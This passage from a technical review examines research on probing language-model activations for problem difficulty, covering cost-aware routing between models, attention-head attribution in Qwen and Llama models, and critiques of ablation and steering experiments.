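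Zhu and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. Their value function, trained on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did no better than guessing on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But they reused the same network on a different model's activations, where the numbers have different meanings, while Ashuach and colleagues always fitted a new probe for each combination of models.

### Choosing a model for each problem

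Routing, which means sending each problem to the model that seems most suitable, is a practical test of whether these predictions are good enough to use. Lugoloobi and colleagues choose the model i with the highest value of

pᵢ − λcᵢ

where pᵢ is the probe's estimate of the chance that the model will succeed, cᵢ is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the importance of cost. Suppose a cheap model has p = 0.80 and c = 0.1, and an expensive one has p = 0.95 and c = 1. With λ = 0.1, the values are 0.79 and 0.85, so the problem goes to the expensive model. With λ = 0.2, they are 0.78 and 0.75, and it goes to the cheap one.

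The router could choose between two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three levels of effort. These are the results for the 5,000 MATH test problems, with five answers per problem:

| Choice | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort, for every problem | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort, for every problem | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
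| Router, λ = 0.02 | 92.8% | $20.46 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect knowledge of which models succeed | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router matches the most accurate single model at 69% lower cost. Lugoloobi and colleagues write in the conference version of their abstract that routing can "exceed" the best model while cutting costs by up to 70%, but at that saving the router solves only about five more problems out of 5,000.

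High effort is also a poor baseline, because it costs more than three times as much as medium effort and solves only 0.6 percentage points more of the problems. Using medium effort for every problem would save about 71%, slightly more than the router saves, without any probes. The router's real benefit is that it solves more problems than any single model. It solves 92.8% for $20.46, while randomly splitting the problems between medium and high effort would solve about 91.6% for the same money. On GSM8K the router has no advantage, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone is as accurate and slightly cheaper.

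A router can choose between models using probes trained on the activations of other models. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, used activations from open models to predict the success of 11 large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose activations are not public. Activations from Qwen3.5-122B worked best, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.91. The questions came from ten benchmarks, so some of this performance may come from recognising the benchmark. A full router using a small neural network answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% for the best single model, and cost 74% less than the most expensive model. Using activations added 2.6 percentage points over the best router that used only the text of the questions, which answered 74% correctly.

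The advantage depends on which models are available. In a second pool, where all nine models solved more than half of the questions, Varshney and colleagues' router beat the best single model by only 1.2 percentage points. The advantage also depends on training with similar questions. When they left Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, out of the training data, the average AUROC on its questions was 0.64.

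*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that routers built from basic classifiers on one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can compete with more complex designs. Costs are harder to estimate than the formula above implies, because a model's cost varies from problem to problem. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) found that on LiveCodeBench, a single model's answers can be 11 to 121 times longer for problems near the top of its range than for those near the bottom. A linear probe on a small model's activations can also predict these lengths, so the router can avoid sending a problem to a model that is cheap on average but would write a very long answer to that problem.

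## Which attention heads carry the difficulty signal?

Any difficulty signal at the prompt's final token must have come through attention heads, and Lee and colleagues tried to identify which ones. They scored each head by how much more it adds to the probe's reading on hard problems than on easy ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they singled out eight heads, all in the last layer.

### Scoring one head at a time

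Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 attention heads, and each head produces 128 numbers for the final token. The layer joins the numbers from all the heads into one list of 3,584, multiplies it by a matrix called the *output projection*, W, and adds the product to the residual stream.

To isolate head i, Lee and colleagues keep its 128 numbers, uᵢ, set the other heads' numbers to zero, and apply the projection:

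zᵢ = W (0, …, 0, uᵢ, 0, …, 0)

Because the projection is linear, zᵢ is that head's contribution to the attention output, and the 28 contributions sum to the full output. Lee and colleagues call this "selective attention ablation", but they run the model with all heads active and introduce the zeros only in later calculations on the results.

The next step measures how far the head's share lies along the difficulty direction w:

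sᵢ = (zᵢ · w) / ‖w‖

Lee and colleagues average sᵢ over a batch of problems at DeepMath level 9 and over a batch at level 3, then subtract:

Δᵢ = (mean of sᵢ on hard problems) − (mean of sᵢ on easy problems)

In a toy example, a layer has three heads, activations of two numbers, and w = (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. The table gives each head's average share.

| Head | Share on easy problems | Share on hard problems | Easy mean of s | Hard mean of s | Δ |
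|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (3, 3) | 2.2 | 4.2 | +2.0 |
| B | (1, 3) | (2, 0.5) | 3.0 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| C | (−2, −1) | (−3, −1.5) | −2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

For head A on easy problems, the calculation is (0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2) / 0.5 = 2.2. Multiplying Δ by the length of w converts it to difficulty levels. Head A therefore widens the gap between hard and easy probe scores by 1 level, while B narrows it by 0.7 and C by 0.5.

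### What a negative score means

Lee and colleagues describe heads with positive scores as identifying difficult problems and heads with negative scores as identifying simple ones. Deng, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the same formula and interpretation in *I²B-LPO*, a paper on training models to explore more varied solutions. They write that a head with a clearly negative score "is activated to identify **simple** problems".

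A negative Δ means only that the head contributes less to the probe score on hard problems than on easy ones. Head C in the toy layer has a negative Δ, yet its output is one and a half times as large on hard problems. If anything, it responds to difficulty, but its output points away from w. Below, "easy head" and "hard head" refer only to the sign of Δ.

The score also ignores how much a head's contribution varies from problem to problem. Suppose one head has Δ = 1 and its contributions have a standard deviation of 5 at each difficulty level, while another has Δ = 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The first head's score is more than three times the second's, but if the contributions are normally distributed, the first head ranks a hard problem above an easy one only 56% of the time, compared with 98% for the second.

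A head that responds to the style of contest problems could also get a large positive or negative score, because DeepMath's level 3 problems come from a different source than most of its hard problems.

### The heads found in three models

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues label heads 10, 11, 12 and 13 of the last layer "easy" and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 "hard". They picked these heads from a heat map of the scores and give no threshold or margins of error. Scores are close to zero in the early layers and grow more distinct with depth.

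Six of the eight heads may draw on the same information. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the 28 heads in each layer of the 7B model share only four sets of keys and values. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) reports that in the vision version of the model, counting from 0, heads 0 to 6 share the first set, heads 7 to 13 the second, and so on. If Lee and colleagues also count from 0, as most code does, then "hard" heads 7 and 8 and all four "easy" heads average the same values. These heads differ only in how they weight the tokens and how the output projection transforms the result, so their opposite signs could come from one signal that the layer adds in some places and subtracts in others. However, the formulas in their paper number the heads from 1, which would put head 7 in the first group.

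Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows almost no pattern, and only head 14 in the last layer stands out, as a "hard" head. Lee and colleagues suggest that the quality of pre-training explains the difference and probably affects how well a model perceives difficulty. But the Llama probe predicts the DeepMath labels nearly as well as the Qwen probe and holds up better after the controls for topic, length and entropy. A simpler explanation is that many heads in Llama each contribute a little.

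The scores aren't on a common scale across models, either. If one model's activations are ten times smaller than another's, its probe needs weights ten times larger to give the same predictions. Dividing by ‖w‖ then makes every head's score ten times smaller, even if each head contributes the same share of the gap between hard and easy problems. Llama's heat map could therefore be faint partly because its activations are smaller. Expressing each Δ as a share of the model's total gap would remove this difference.

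### A reversal after distillation?

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, heads 10 to 13 of the last layer have the opposite sign from the same heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and some other heads change partially. Lee and colleagues attribute the reversal to distillation, which trained the model on DeepSeek-R1's output. They compare the distilled model with what they call "the original model".

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, as the starting point for the distilled model, rather than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepSeek fine-tuned it for two or three passes over 800,000 examples. The two models in the comparison are therefore related but were trained differently, and the signs might already have differed before distillation. Running the same analysis on Qwen2.5-Math-7B would show whether they did.

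A head's score can also change sign when the head itself hasn't changed, because each model has its own probe and a different difficulty direction can reverse the score. In the toy layer, replacing w = (0.3, 0.4) with (0.4, −0.3) changes head B's score from −1.4 to +2.3, although its output is unchanged. This could easily happen in practice, because activations have thousands of numbers and several quite different weight vectors may predict difficulty about equally well. Lee and colleagues fit their probes without a ridge penalty, which leaves the weights less constrained. Refitting one model's probe on several random samples of problems would show how often scores switch sign without any change to the model.

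### What direct attribution leaves out

Lee and colleagues' method is a form of *direct attribution*: it credits a head for what it adds along the chosen direction and ignores what later parts of the model do with its output. The complete account would be

gap in probe score = ‖w‖ × (sum of Δ over all heads in all layers + sum of Δ over all feed-forward blocks)

If every prompt ends with the same token, that token's embedding adds nothing to the difference in probe score between levels. Qwen's average probe score rises by about 6.9 between level 3 and level 9, so the terms on the right, which include 784 heads and 28 feed-forward blocks, must add up to that. Lee and colleagues score the heads but not the blocks, and they don't report how much of the gap the eight chosen heads supply, which could be most of it or very little. In the toy layer, the three head scores add up to −0.4, so if that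 model's probe gives hard problems higher scores, the difference must come from feed-forward blocks or earlier layers.

Even this account is exact only if the probe reads the activation before the model's final normalisation, which rescales the activation by an amount that depends on the problem. Lee and colleagues don't specify whether their "final-layer representation" is taken before or after normalisation.

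Direct attribution ignores later processing, which matters most for early heads. A head in layer 10 might compute a problem's difficulty and write it in a direction the probe doesn't use, and a head in the last layer might then copy it to the probe's direction. Direct attribution would assign the whole signal to the second head. Probes at middle layers also work well, so the last-layer pattern is weak evidence that difficulty is computed in the last layer.

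The last layer is also an odd place for a signal meant to guide reasoning. Attention at later tokens uses only the activations that enter each layer, so what the last layer adds at the end of the prompt can affect only the choice of the answer's first token. Some of the eight heads may simply make different opening words more likely for different kinds of problem.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found another way in which the method can mislead. They studied a small language model with four layers, and tracked how much of one component's output b remains in the residual stream a:

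projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

For one first-layer head, the ratio stayed at about 1 until the third layer, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer subtracted what the early head had added. When Janiak and colleagues removed the early head's output from their input, the ratio stayed at 0.91. According to direct attribution, the early head raised the model's confidence in certain words, but the later heads cancelled about 61% of that contribution on average.

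Similar erasure could produce an "easy" head. Suppose earlier layers have added 4 units along w on easy problems and 10 on hard ones, and a head in the last layer removes a fifth of that total. It contributes −0.8 on easy problems and −2 on hard ones, so its Δ is −1.2 even though it doesn't detect easy problems. Lee and colleagues' results can't rule this out for heads 10 to 13, but no one has shown that it happens in Qwen.

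Lee and colleagues' method is safer in one respect than the version Janiak and colleagues criticise, because it subtracts the mean for easy problems from the mean for hard ones. This cancels constant contributions, such as that of the early head in the small model, which received the same credit even when its input was unrelated text. Janiak and colleagues recommend adding activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with one from another input and then runs the rest of the model, so that indirect effects count too. Lee and colleagues instead follow up by rescaling the eight heads.

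### A separate probe for each head

The main alternative is to fit a new probe to every head's output. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) did this for truthfulness. It trained a classifier on each head's output at the last token of each question-answer pair, using four fifths of the examples, and ranked the heads by accuracy on the rest. For many heads the classifier did no better than chance, but for a few it did much better.

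This approach would find difficulty signals that direct attribution misses. If a head's average output differs by (4, −3) between hard and easy problems, its Δ in the toy layer is zero because that difference is at right angles to w. A probe trained on that head's output could still separate the problems. The method works equally well at any layer, since it doesn't require all heads to use the same direction.

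When each head is probed separately, the accuracies can't be added together, so ten heads that carry copies of the same information would all look important. Testing 784 heads also means that some will score well by chance. With 200 validation problems, half of them hard, the best of 784 useless heads would be right about 61% of the time. Lugoloobi and Russell mention per-head probes but fit theirs to the whole activation, and Lee and colleagues use only a single direction, so neither study shows which heads would do best on their own.

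Per-head probes of truthfulness offer a comparison for the reversal. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well each head's output distinguishes truthful answers from hallucinated ones, both in language models and in later versions that can also handle images. Within the Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families, the heads' accuracies in the two versions correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98. With a different dataset for each model, the correlations were 0.51 to 0.64 within the Vicuna family and 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B.

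This is compatible with the reversal because Choi and colleagues measure accuracy, which would stay exactly the same if a head began to add its signal in the opposite direction. Heads 10 to 13 stand out in both of Lee and colleagues' Qwen-based models, which fits with further training leaving the important heads in place, although the sign of their signal changed.

### Other studies of heads and features

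Deng and colleagues report the only other head scores for DeepMath. They say their training method activates difficulty-sensitive heads in layers 24 to 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, which are the last four layers if they number them from 0. They take this as a sign that the method engages deep reasoning. But they use Lee and colleagues' formula, which favours late layers, so their result isn't independent evidence of where the difficulty signal is.

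Studdiford and Lupyan (*Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, 2026) come closer to tracing human difficulty to particular heads, though for everyday reasoning instead of maths. They gave 142 people short problems, such as what happens to coffee on the table when someone turns on the stove. Small changes in content had large effects. When the problem mentioned coffee, 79% of people correctly answered that it gets colder, but fewer than 1% did when it mentioned stew instead.

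To classify the attention heads of gemma-4-12b, researchers made six variants of each of 455 problems. Three changed a relation that matters to the answer, for example by replacing north with south, and three changed only the content, for example by replacing a painting with a mountain. They patched each head's activation from a variant into the model's run on the original problem and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers moved. This method captures indirect effects and selects heads by their influence on the answer, without using a difficulty direction.

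Probes on the heads most sensitive to content predicted human accuracy on held-out problems better than probes on the heads most sensitive to relations. Setting the content-sensitive heads to zero also reduced the match between the model's answers and human accuracy more than removing random heads did. The content-sensitive heads tend to lie in earlier layers than the relation-sensitive ones and, unlike Lee and colleagues' eight heads, are not confined to the end of the model. Both kinds of head improve the prediction much less once the analysis includes the model's own answers. The content-sensitive heads therefore probably predict human difficulty largely because the problems that are hard for people are also hard for the model.

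Other researchers look for features instead of heads. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, drawn from a large set of learned directions. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) searched two small Gemma 3 models for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, so their study concerns model difficulty. They discarded features that mainly tracked the prompt's format, the order or letters of the answers, or the text's topic and length, then changed the remaining ones. This shifted the model's preference between answers more than changing random features did, but it rarely corrected an answer, and the direction of the effect varied with the prompt's format.

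For comparison, Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted an earlier method that selects features by direct attribution. Its features predicted errors and had large effects on the model's preferences, but 95.5% of them failed the check for format and content. A feature fails this check if it ranks in the top fifth on any of four measures, so about 59% would fail by chance if the measures were independent. The actual failure rate is much higher, which shows how easily direct attribution can select components that respond to something other than the property of interest.

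Selecting components by the difference between two sets of texts carries the same risk. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested features selected for being more active on reasoning text than on other text, and found that many tracked words and phrases typical of such text. Lee and colleagues also score heads by contrasting two sets of texts, so it would be useful to recompute their scores on hard and easy problems from the same source and topic.

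## Do ablations confirm the role of these heads?

Lee and colleagues chose eight heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by direct attribution, rescaled the heads' outputs, and measured the probe score again. They write in their abstract that their ablation experiments "prove the accuracy of the location". The first experiment could not prove this, because they used the same probe to choose the heads and to measure the result. In a second experiment with separate probes, the Qwen heads did worse than heads picked at random.

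### Three ways to remove a head

An ablation replaces a component's output and then runs the rest of the model. Suppose one number in a head's output is 10 on every easy problem and 12 on every hard one, and half the problems are hard. *Zero ablation* sets the number to 0. *Mean ablation* sets it to its average, 11. *Resample ablation* replaces it with its value on another problem chosen at random, which is either 10 or 12.

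All three ablations remove the link between the head's output and the current problem, but zero ablation also removes the part of that output that is constant across problems. Later components may depend on that constant part for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses zero ablation because mean ablation barely separated one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads in some way.

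*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from an ablation into *deletion*, the loss of information about the input, and *spoofing*, the harm done when the replacement value misleads later components. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using sentences it has to complete with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. About nine tenths of the typical zero-ablation effect was therefore due to spoofing.

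Lee and colleagues multiply head outputs by 0.1 or 2.0 instead of replacing them. In the example, a value of 12 becomes 1.2 or 24, and neither ever occurs normally. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such interventions on a common scale. If a is the component's normal value on a problem, a′ its value on a matched problem of the opposite kind, and v the value that the researcher sets, the dose is

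λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

Leaving the value unchanged gives a dose of 1, replacing it with the midpoint gives 0, and replacing it with the opposite problem's value gives −1. For the hard problem in the example, zero ablation gives a dose of −11, and scaling by 0.1 and 2.0 gives doses of −9.8 and 13. The doses are much closer to zero if the constant part is small. For a head whose output is −1 on easy problems and 1 on hard ones, the same two factors would give doses of 0.1 and 2.

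Ahmad and colleagues tested four models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on judging whether statements are true. At doses between −1 and 1, the contributions of later components changed almost linearly with the dose. Below −1 the response levelled off, so an extreme dose does not reliably show what a component does at its normal strength.

### Necessary or sufficient?

Copying activations between problems can test either necessity or sufficiency, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If copying a head's output from an easy problem into the run on a hard one lowers the probe score, the head was necessary for the high score. If copying its output from a hard problem into the run on an easy one raises the score, the head is sufficient to produce a higher score.

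A head can pass a test of necessity but fail a test of sufficiency, or the reverse. If two heads carry the same difficulty signal and a later component needs only one of them, removing either head changes nothing, although each is sufficient. If the later component needs both, removing either one breaks the signal, but restoring only one after both are removed does not bring it back.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ran two tests of this kind on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text. They selected 12 sets of 100 heads by how much attention the heads paid to the relevant part of an image. When they stopped the heads from attending to the image, two of the sets had a larger effect than any of 250 random sets from the same layers. When they forced the heads to attend to a chosen region, none of the 12 sets changed the model's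 answers significantly more than random sets did.

Lee and colleagues' rescaling is closer to the second of these tests. It shows whether turning the heads up or down changes the probe score, but not whether the model needs them to separate hard problems from easy ones.

### Compensation by other components

Removing an important head may have little effect because other components make up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this for whole attention layers in language models. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the other layers replaced about 70% of what the ablation removed.

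*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines three heads in GPT-2 small that help the model choose the right name in a sentence. Removing all three changes the model's preference for that name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate effects would suggest.

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues disagree, arguing that the compensating components were opposing the main signal all along, and that removing the signal also removes this opposition. Of the 81 downstream components they examined, 52 behaved this way and 16 reinforced the signal.

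The eight Qwen heads are in the last layer, so no later head can compensate for them, but the layer's feed-forward block and the final normalisation still come after them. One of the strongest opposing components that Ahmad and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a feed-forward neuron in layer 27, which is the last layer if they count from 0. It opposed true-or-false judgements, so it may have nothing to do with difficulty, but it shows that this block can work against earlier components.

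Normalisation can compensate for a removed head without any component responding to the loss. It divides the activation by a measure of its size, so if removing a head shrinks the activation, the contributions of the remaining components get larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although the amount varies greatly. In one small model, zeroing a last-layer head that favoured the correct next word sometimes raised that word's score. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation in their experiments to normalisation, but they changed single neurons, which should affect the activation's size less than removing a whole head.

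Redundancy is probably a bigger problem than compensation when ablating the heads Lee and colleagues study. Probes also work well in the middle layers, so removing heads from the last layer would leave much of the difficulty information in the residual stream.

### The first rescaling experiment

To raise the probe score, Lee and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the four "easy" heads by 0.1 and those of the four "hard" heads by 2.0. To lower it, they swapped the two factors. The table gives the mean probe score at four of the 13 DeepMath levels they tested.

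| DeepMath level | No change | Lowering | Raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Gap between levels 3 and 9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 6.4 |

The mean moves in the intended direction at all 13 levels. Lee and colleagues report the changes as percentages, which makes the lowering effect look strongest on easy problems (40.7% at level 3 and 26.0% at level 9). But measured in difficulty levels, the drop is larger at level 9 (2.5) than at level 3 (1.1). Differences in levels are easier to interpret than percentages because the scale has no natural zero.

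They also applied the factors in the right place, before the output projection mixes the heads together. Zeroing a head-sized slice of the attention output after the projection removes a mixture of all the heads. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) compared this method with correctly removing single heads in GPT-2 small. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.06, and their top five heads did not overlap.

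### Why the result is circular

Lee and colleagues chose the heads by how their outputs lie along the difficulty direction w, then measured the effect of rescaling them along the same w. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes *circular analysis*, or "double dipping", as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Using fresh maths problems would not remove the circularity here, because the selection and the test would still use the same probe.

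In the toy layer from the discussion of head scores, A is a "hard" head, and B and C are "easy" heads. The table gives their contributions to the probe score in difficulty levels:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Total after raising (A × 2, B and C × 0.1) | 2.25 | 4.13 |
| Total after lowering (A × 0.1, B and C × 2) | 1.11 | −1.19 |

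The scores go up after "raising" and down after "lowering", but the calculation would be the same if w measured something other than difficulty. Even with a probe fitted to shuffled labels, some heads would contribute more to the score than others, and rescaling them would still change the score.

The head scores compare hard problems with easy ones and ignore the average, so the direction of the average change isn't guaranteed. If nothing comes between the heads and the probe, the selection does guarantee that raising increases the hard-minus-easy gap, because it doubles the heads that increase the gap and reduces those that decrease it almost to zero. In the toy layer, hard problems go from 0.2 levels below easy ones to 1.88 above.

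In Qwen the gap shrank instead, from 6.9 levels to 6.4, which contradicts the most specific prediction that follows from the head scores. Rounding could account for at most 0.2 of the 0.5-level drop. The feed-forward block or the normalisation may have reversed the effect, or the problems in this experiment may have differed from those used to score the heads.

### The levels stay in order

Disturbing the eight heads left the levels almost entirely in order. It should have mixed them up if these heads were the main way that the model separates hard problems from easy ones. When Lee and colleagues lowered the scores, no level had a lower mean than the level below it. When they raised the scores, the only exception was level 8, which averaged 8.5 while level 7.5 averaged 8.6.

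The experiment therefore mostly shifts the reading up or down, since 80% of the gap between levels 3 and 9 remains after lowering the reading and 93% after raising it. Level means could hide changes in the order of individual problems, so correlations before and after the intervention would be more informative.

Lee and colleagues also never suppress both groups of heads at once. Each intervention doubles one group while cutting the other, so neither shows how well the probe would work without any of the eight heads.

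### The test with separate probes

In a revised version of the paper, Lee and colleagues address the circularity by choosing the heads with one set of data and probes and measuring the effect with another. They also compare the chosen heads with two controls, random heads (averaged over five draws) and norm-matched heads, whose outputs are similar in size to those of the chosen heads.

| Model | Intervention meant to lower the score | Intervention meant to raise the score |
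|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chosen heads: −0.135; random heads: −0.370 | Chosen heads: −0.045, the wrong direction |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Chosen heads lower it more than both controls | Norm-matched heads raise it more than the chosen heads |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chosen heads lower it more than both controls | Chosen heads have almost no effect |

For Qwen, rescaling random heads lowers the score nearly three times as much as rescaling the chosen ones. Both interventions on the chosen heads lower the score, which suggests that much of the effect comes from disturbing the model rather than from strengthening or weakening a difficulty signal. As a rough estimate, if the disturbance lowers the score equally in both cases and the intended effects are equal and opposite, the disturbance accounts for a drop of 0.09 and the intended effect is 0.045 in either direction.

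In the first experiment, lowering moved Qwen's mean score by 1.1 to 2.5 levels. If the new figures are also in difficulty levels, the new effect is at least eight times smaller. One would expect this if the first result depended largely on using the same probe twice, though differences in the heads or the problems could also have contributed.

In the other two models, the chosen heads have the advantage only for lowering, so they have it in two of the six comparisons overall. One of these models is Llama, whose heat map showed almost no pattern. Qwen had several heads that stood out, but its chosen heads failed in both directions. A clear heat map therefore seems to be a poor guide to which heads affect the reading. The differences between models also fit Barez and colleagues' warning that an intervention that works in one model may not work in another.

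Even the two favourable results need more random draws. The usual way to compare a chosen set with random sets is to calculate

p = (k + 1) / (R + 1)

where R is the number of random sets and k is the number that do at least as well as the chosen set. With five draws, p can't be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the chosen heads beat every one. It takes at least 19 draws to reach 0.05.

An average over five draws can also be far from the average over many. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) used random heads as controls in an experiment on directing audio models' attention to a chosen speaker. Five random sets, all with the same number of heads in each layer, gave success rates that spanned 64 percentage points in one model and 2.5 in another. Das concludes that a comparison with a single draw can give the wrong sign for the difference. Lee and colleagues' average is better than a single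 draw, but it is hard to know how much better without the spread of the five results.

These results don't support Lee and colleagues' claim that the ablations "prove the accuracy of the location". They also write in their conclusion that the ablations validated the probe's effectiveness. The second experiment supports the narrower conclusion that, in two of the three models, rescaling the chosen heads lowered the probe score more than rescaling the controls did. In Qwen, the model used for the first experiment, the result is evidence against the role claimed for the chosen heads.

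### A better experiment

A proper test would measure how well a probe can still rank problems by difficulty after ablation. Lee and colleagues could divide the problems into three parts. They would use the first to fit a probe and choose heads, the second to fit a new probe, and the third to measure the new probe's Spearman correlation with difficulty before and after ablation. The problems should come from one source, which rules out DeepMath levels below 5, and should cover similar topics at every level.

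If the correlation falls, the heads may have carried information about difficulty, or the ablation may have shifted the activations so that the old probe's weights no longer fit. Fitting a new probe to the ablated activations would distinguish these explanations. If the new probe ranks the problems as well as the old one did before the ablation, the information is still there and other components must be supplying it.

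Swapping outputs between problems would be safer than multiplying them by 0.1 or 2.0, because every value would be one that the head normally produces. It would also allow tests of necessity and sufficiency. For sufficiency, the useful number is the share of the gap that the heads transfer:

(score after the swap − score of the easy problem) / (score of the hard problem − score of the easy problem)

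If an easy problem scores 3, a hard one scores 9, and copying the eight heads' outputs from the hard problem raises the easy one's score to 4.5, the copying closes 25% of the gap. Copying outputs from another problem as easy as the first would show how much of the change comes from the swap itself.

The control heads should also come from the last layer. Its 20 other heads make 125,970 sets of eight, enough for 1,000 random draws. *ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for testing explanations of how models work, goes further and matches each chosen head with one that shares its keys and values. That would be difficult here because six of the eight chosen heads may belong to the same group of seven that share keys and values, which would leave only head 9 as a control for all six.

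Even if ablating the eight heads damaged the difficulty probe more than ablating random heads did, that would not show that the eight are specific to difficulty. In Huang's experiment, five GPT-2 heads chosen for their effect on copying words affected that task far more than random heads did (p = 0.001). Huang then tested whether they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The evidence was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker still when Huang repeated the test with more examples (p = 0.274). The equivalent check here would be to fit probes for topic and prompt length and test whether ablating the eight heads damages them as much as it damages the difficulty probe.

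*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) offers a way to combine these results. It measures *completeness*, C, which is how fully an intervention changes the intended property, and *selectivity*, S, which is how little it changes other properties. Both run from 0 to 1, and the overall score is 2CS / (C + S). For example, an ablation that removes nearly all of the difficulty signal but also most of the topic signal might have C = 0.9 and S = 0.2, which gives a score of 0.33.

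## Does the model use the difficulty signal when it solves problems?

An intervention can raise a problem's probe score without changing the model's answer. It shows that the model uses the difficulty signal only if it also changes the model's answers in a way consistent with a change in difficulty.

Most studies look at answer length, because models usually write more on harder problems. If a model uses the difficulty signal to decide how much to write, raising the signal should lengthen its answers and lowering it should shorten them.

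### Rescaling attention heads

Lee and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where answers became 3 to 15% shorter when they rescaled the eight chosen heads to raise the probe score.

| DeepMath level | Tokens, no change | Tokens, raising | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 809 | 692 | −14.5% |
| 3.5 | 971 | 848 | −12.7% |
| 4 | 1,108 | 938 | −15.3% |
| 4.5 | 1,009 | 980 | −2.9% |
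| 5 | 1,060 | 1,015 | −4.2% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that Qwen gives up early on problems that seem hard, noting that some models write less on very hard problems. But Qwen's normal answers are longer at level 5 than at level 3. At level 3, the intervention raised the average probe score to slightly above its normal value at level 4. If length followed the score, the level 3 answers would have grown from 809 tokens to about 1,100, but they shrank to 692. These runs also have no accuracy figures, so the shorter answers may have been just as good.

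This first test had no control heads. The later tests did, and the table compares the chosen heads with control heads whose outputs are similar in size. A negative number means a lower score or a shorter answer than with the control heads.

| Model | Aim | Difference in probe score | Difference in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Lower the score | +0.02 | −89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Raise the score | −0.11 | +36 |
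| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Lower the score | −1.19 | −49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Raise the score | −0.45 | −101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Raise the score | +0.03 | +289 |

The effects on length are probably real. Lee and colleagues report nine differences, including comparisons with random heads and with no intervention, all with p-values below 0.01. Three models, two interventions and three comparisons would give 18 tests, but eight of the nine differences would still be significant after correcting for that many.

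The effects don't look like those of a difficulty signal, though. The two interventions should have opposite effects, but both shortened the DeepSeek model's answers. The one meant to raise the score lengthened Llama's. Qwen's answers changed in the expected directions, but its probe scores did not. In Llama, the answers became much longer while the score hardly moved, so the extra length can't have come from a change in the difficulty that the probe measures.

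A simpler explanation is that these heads help choose words. They are in the last layer, and Lee and colleagues rescale them at every token, so the intervention directly changes which word the model writes next and could easily make it more or less likely to add another step or stop. The tests therefore support the claim that the heads influence the output, but not that they represent difficulty.

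### Steering a small model towards "easy"

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the difficulty direction itself while it solved the 500 problems of MATH500. Steering replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αw

where w is the direction and α sets the strength. They tried values of α from −3, towards "easy", to 3, towards "hard".

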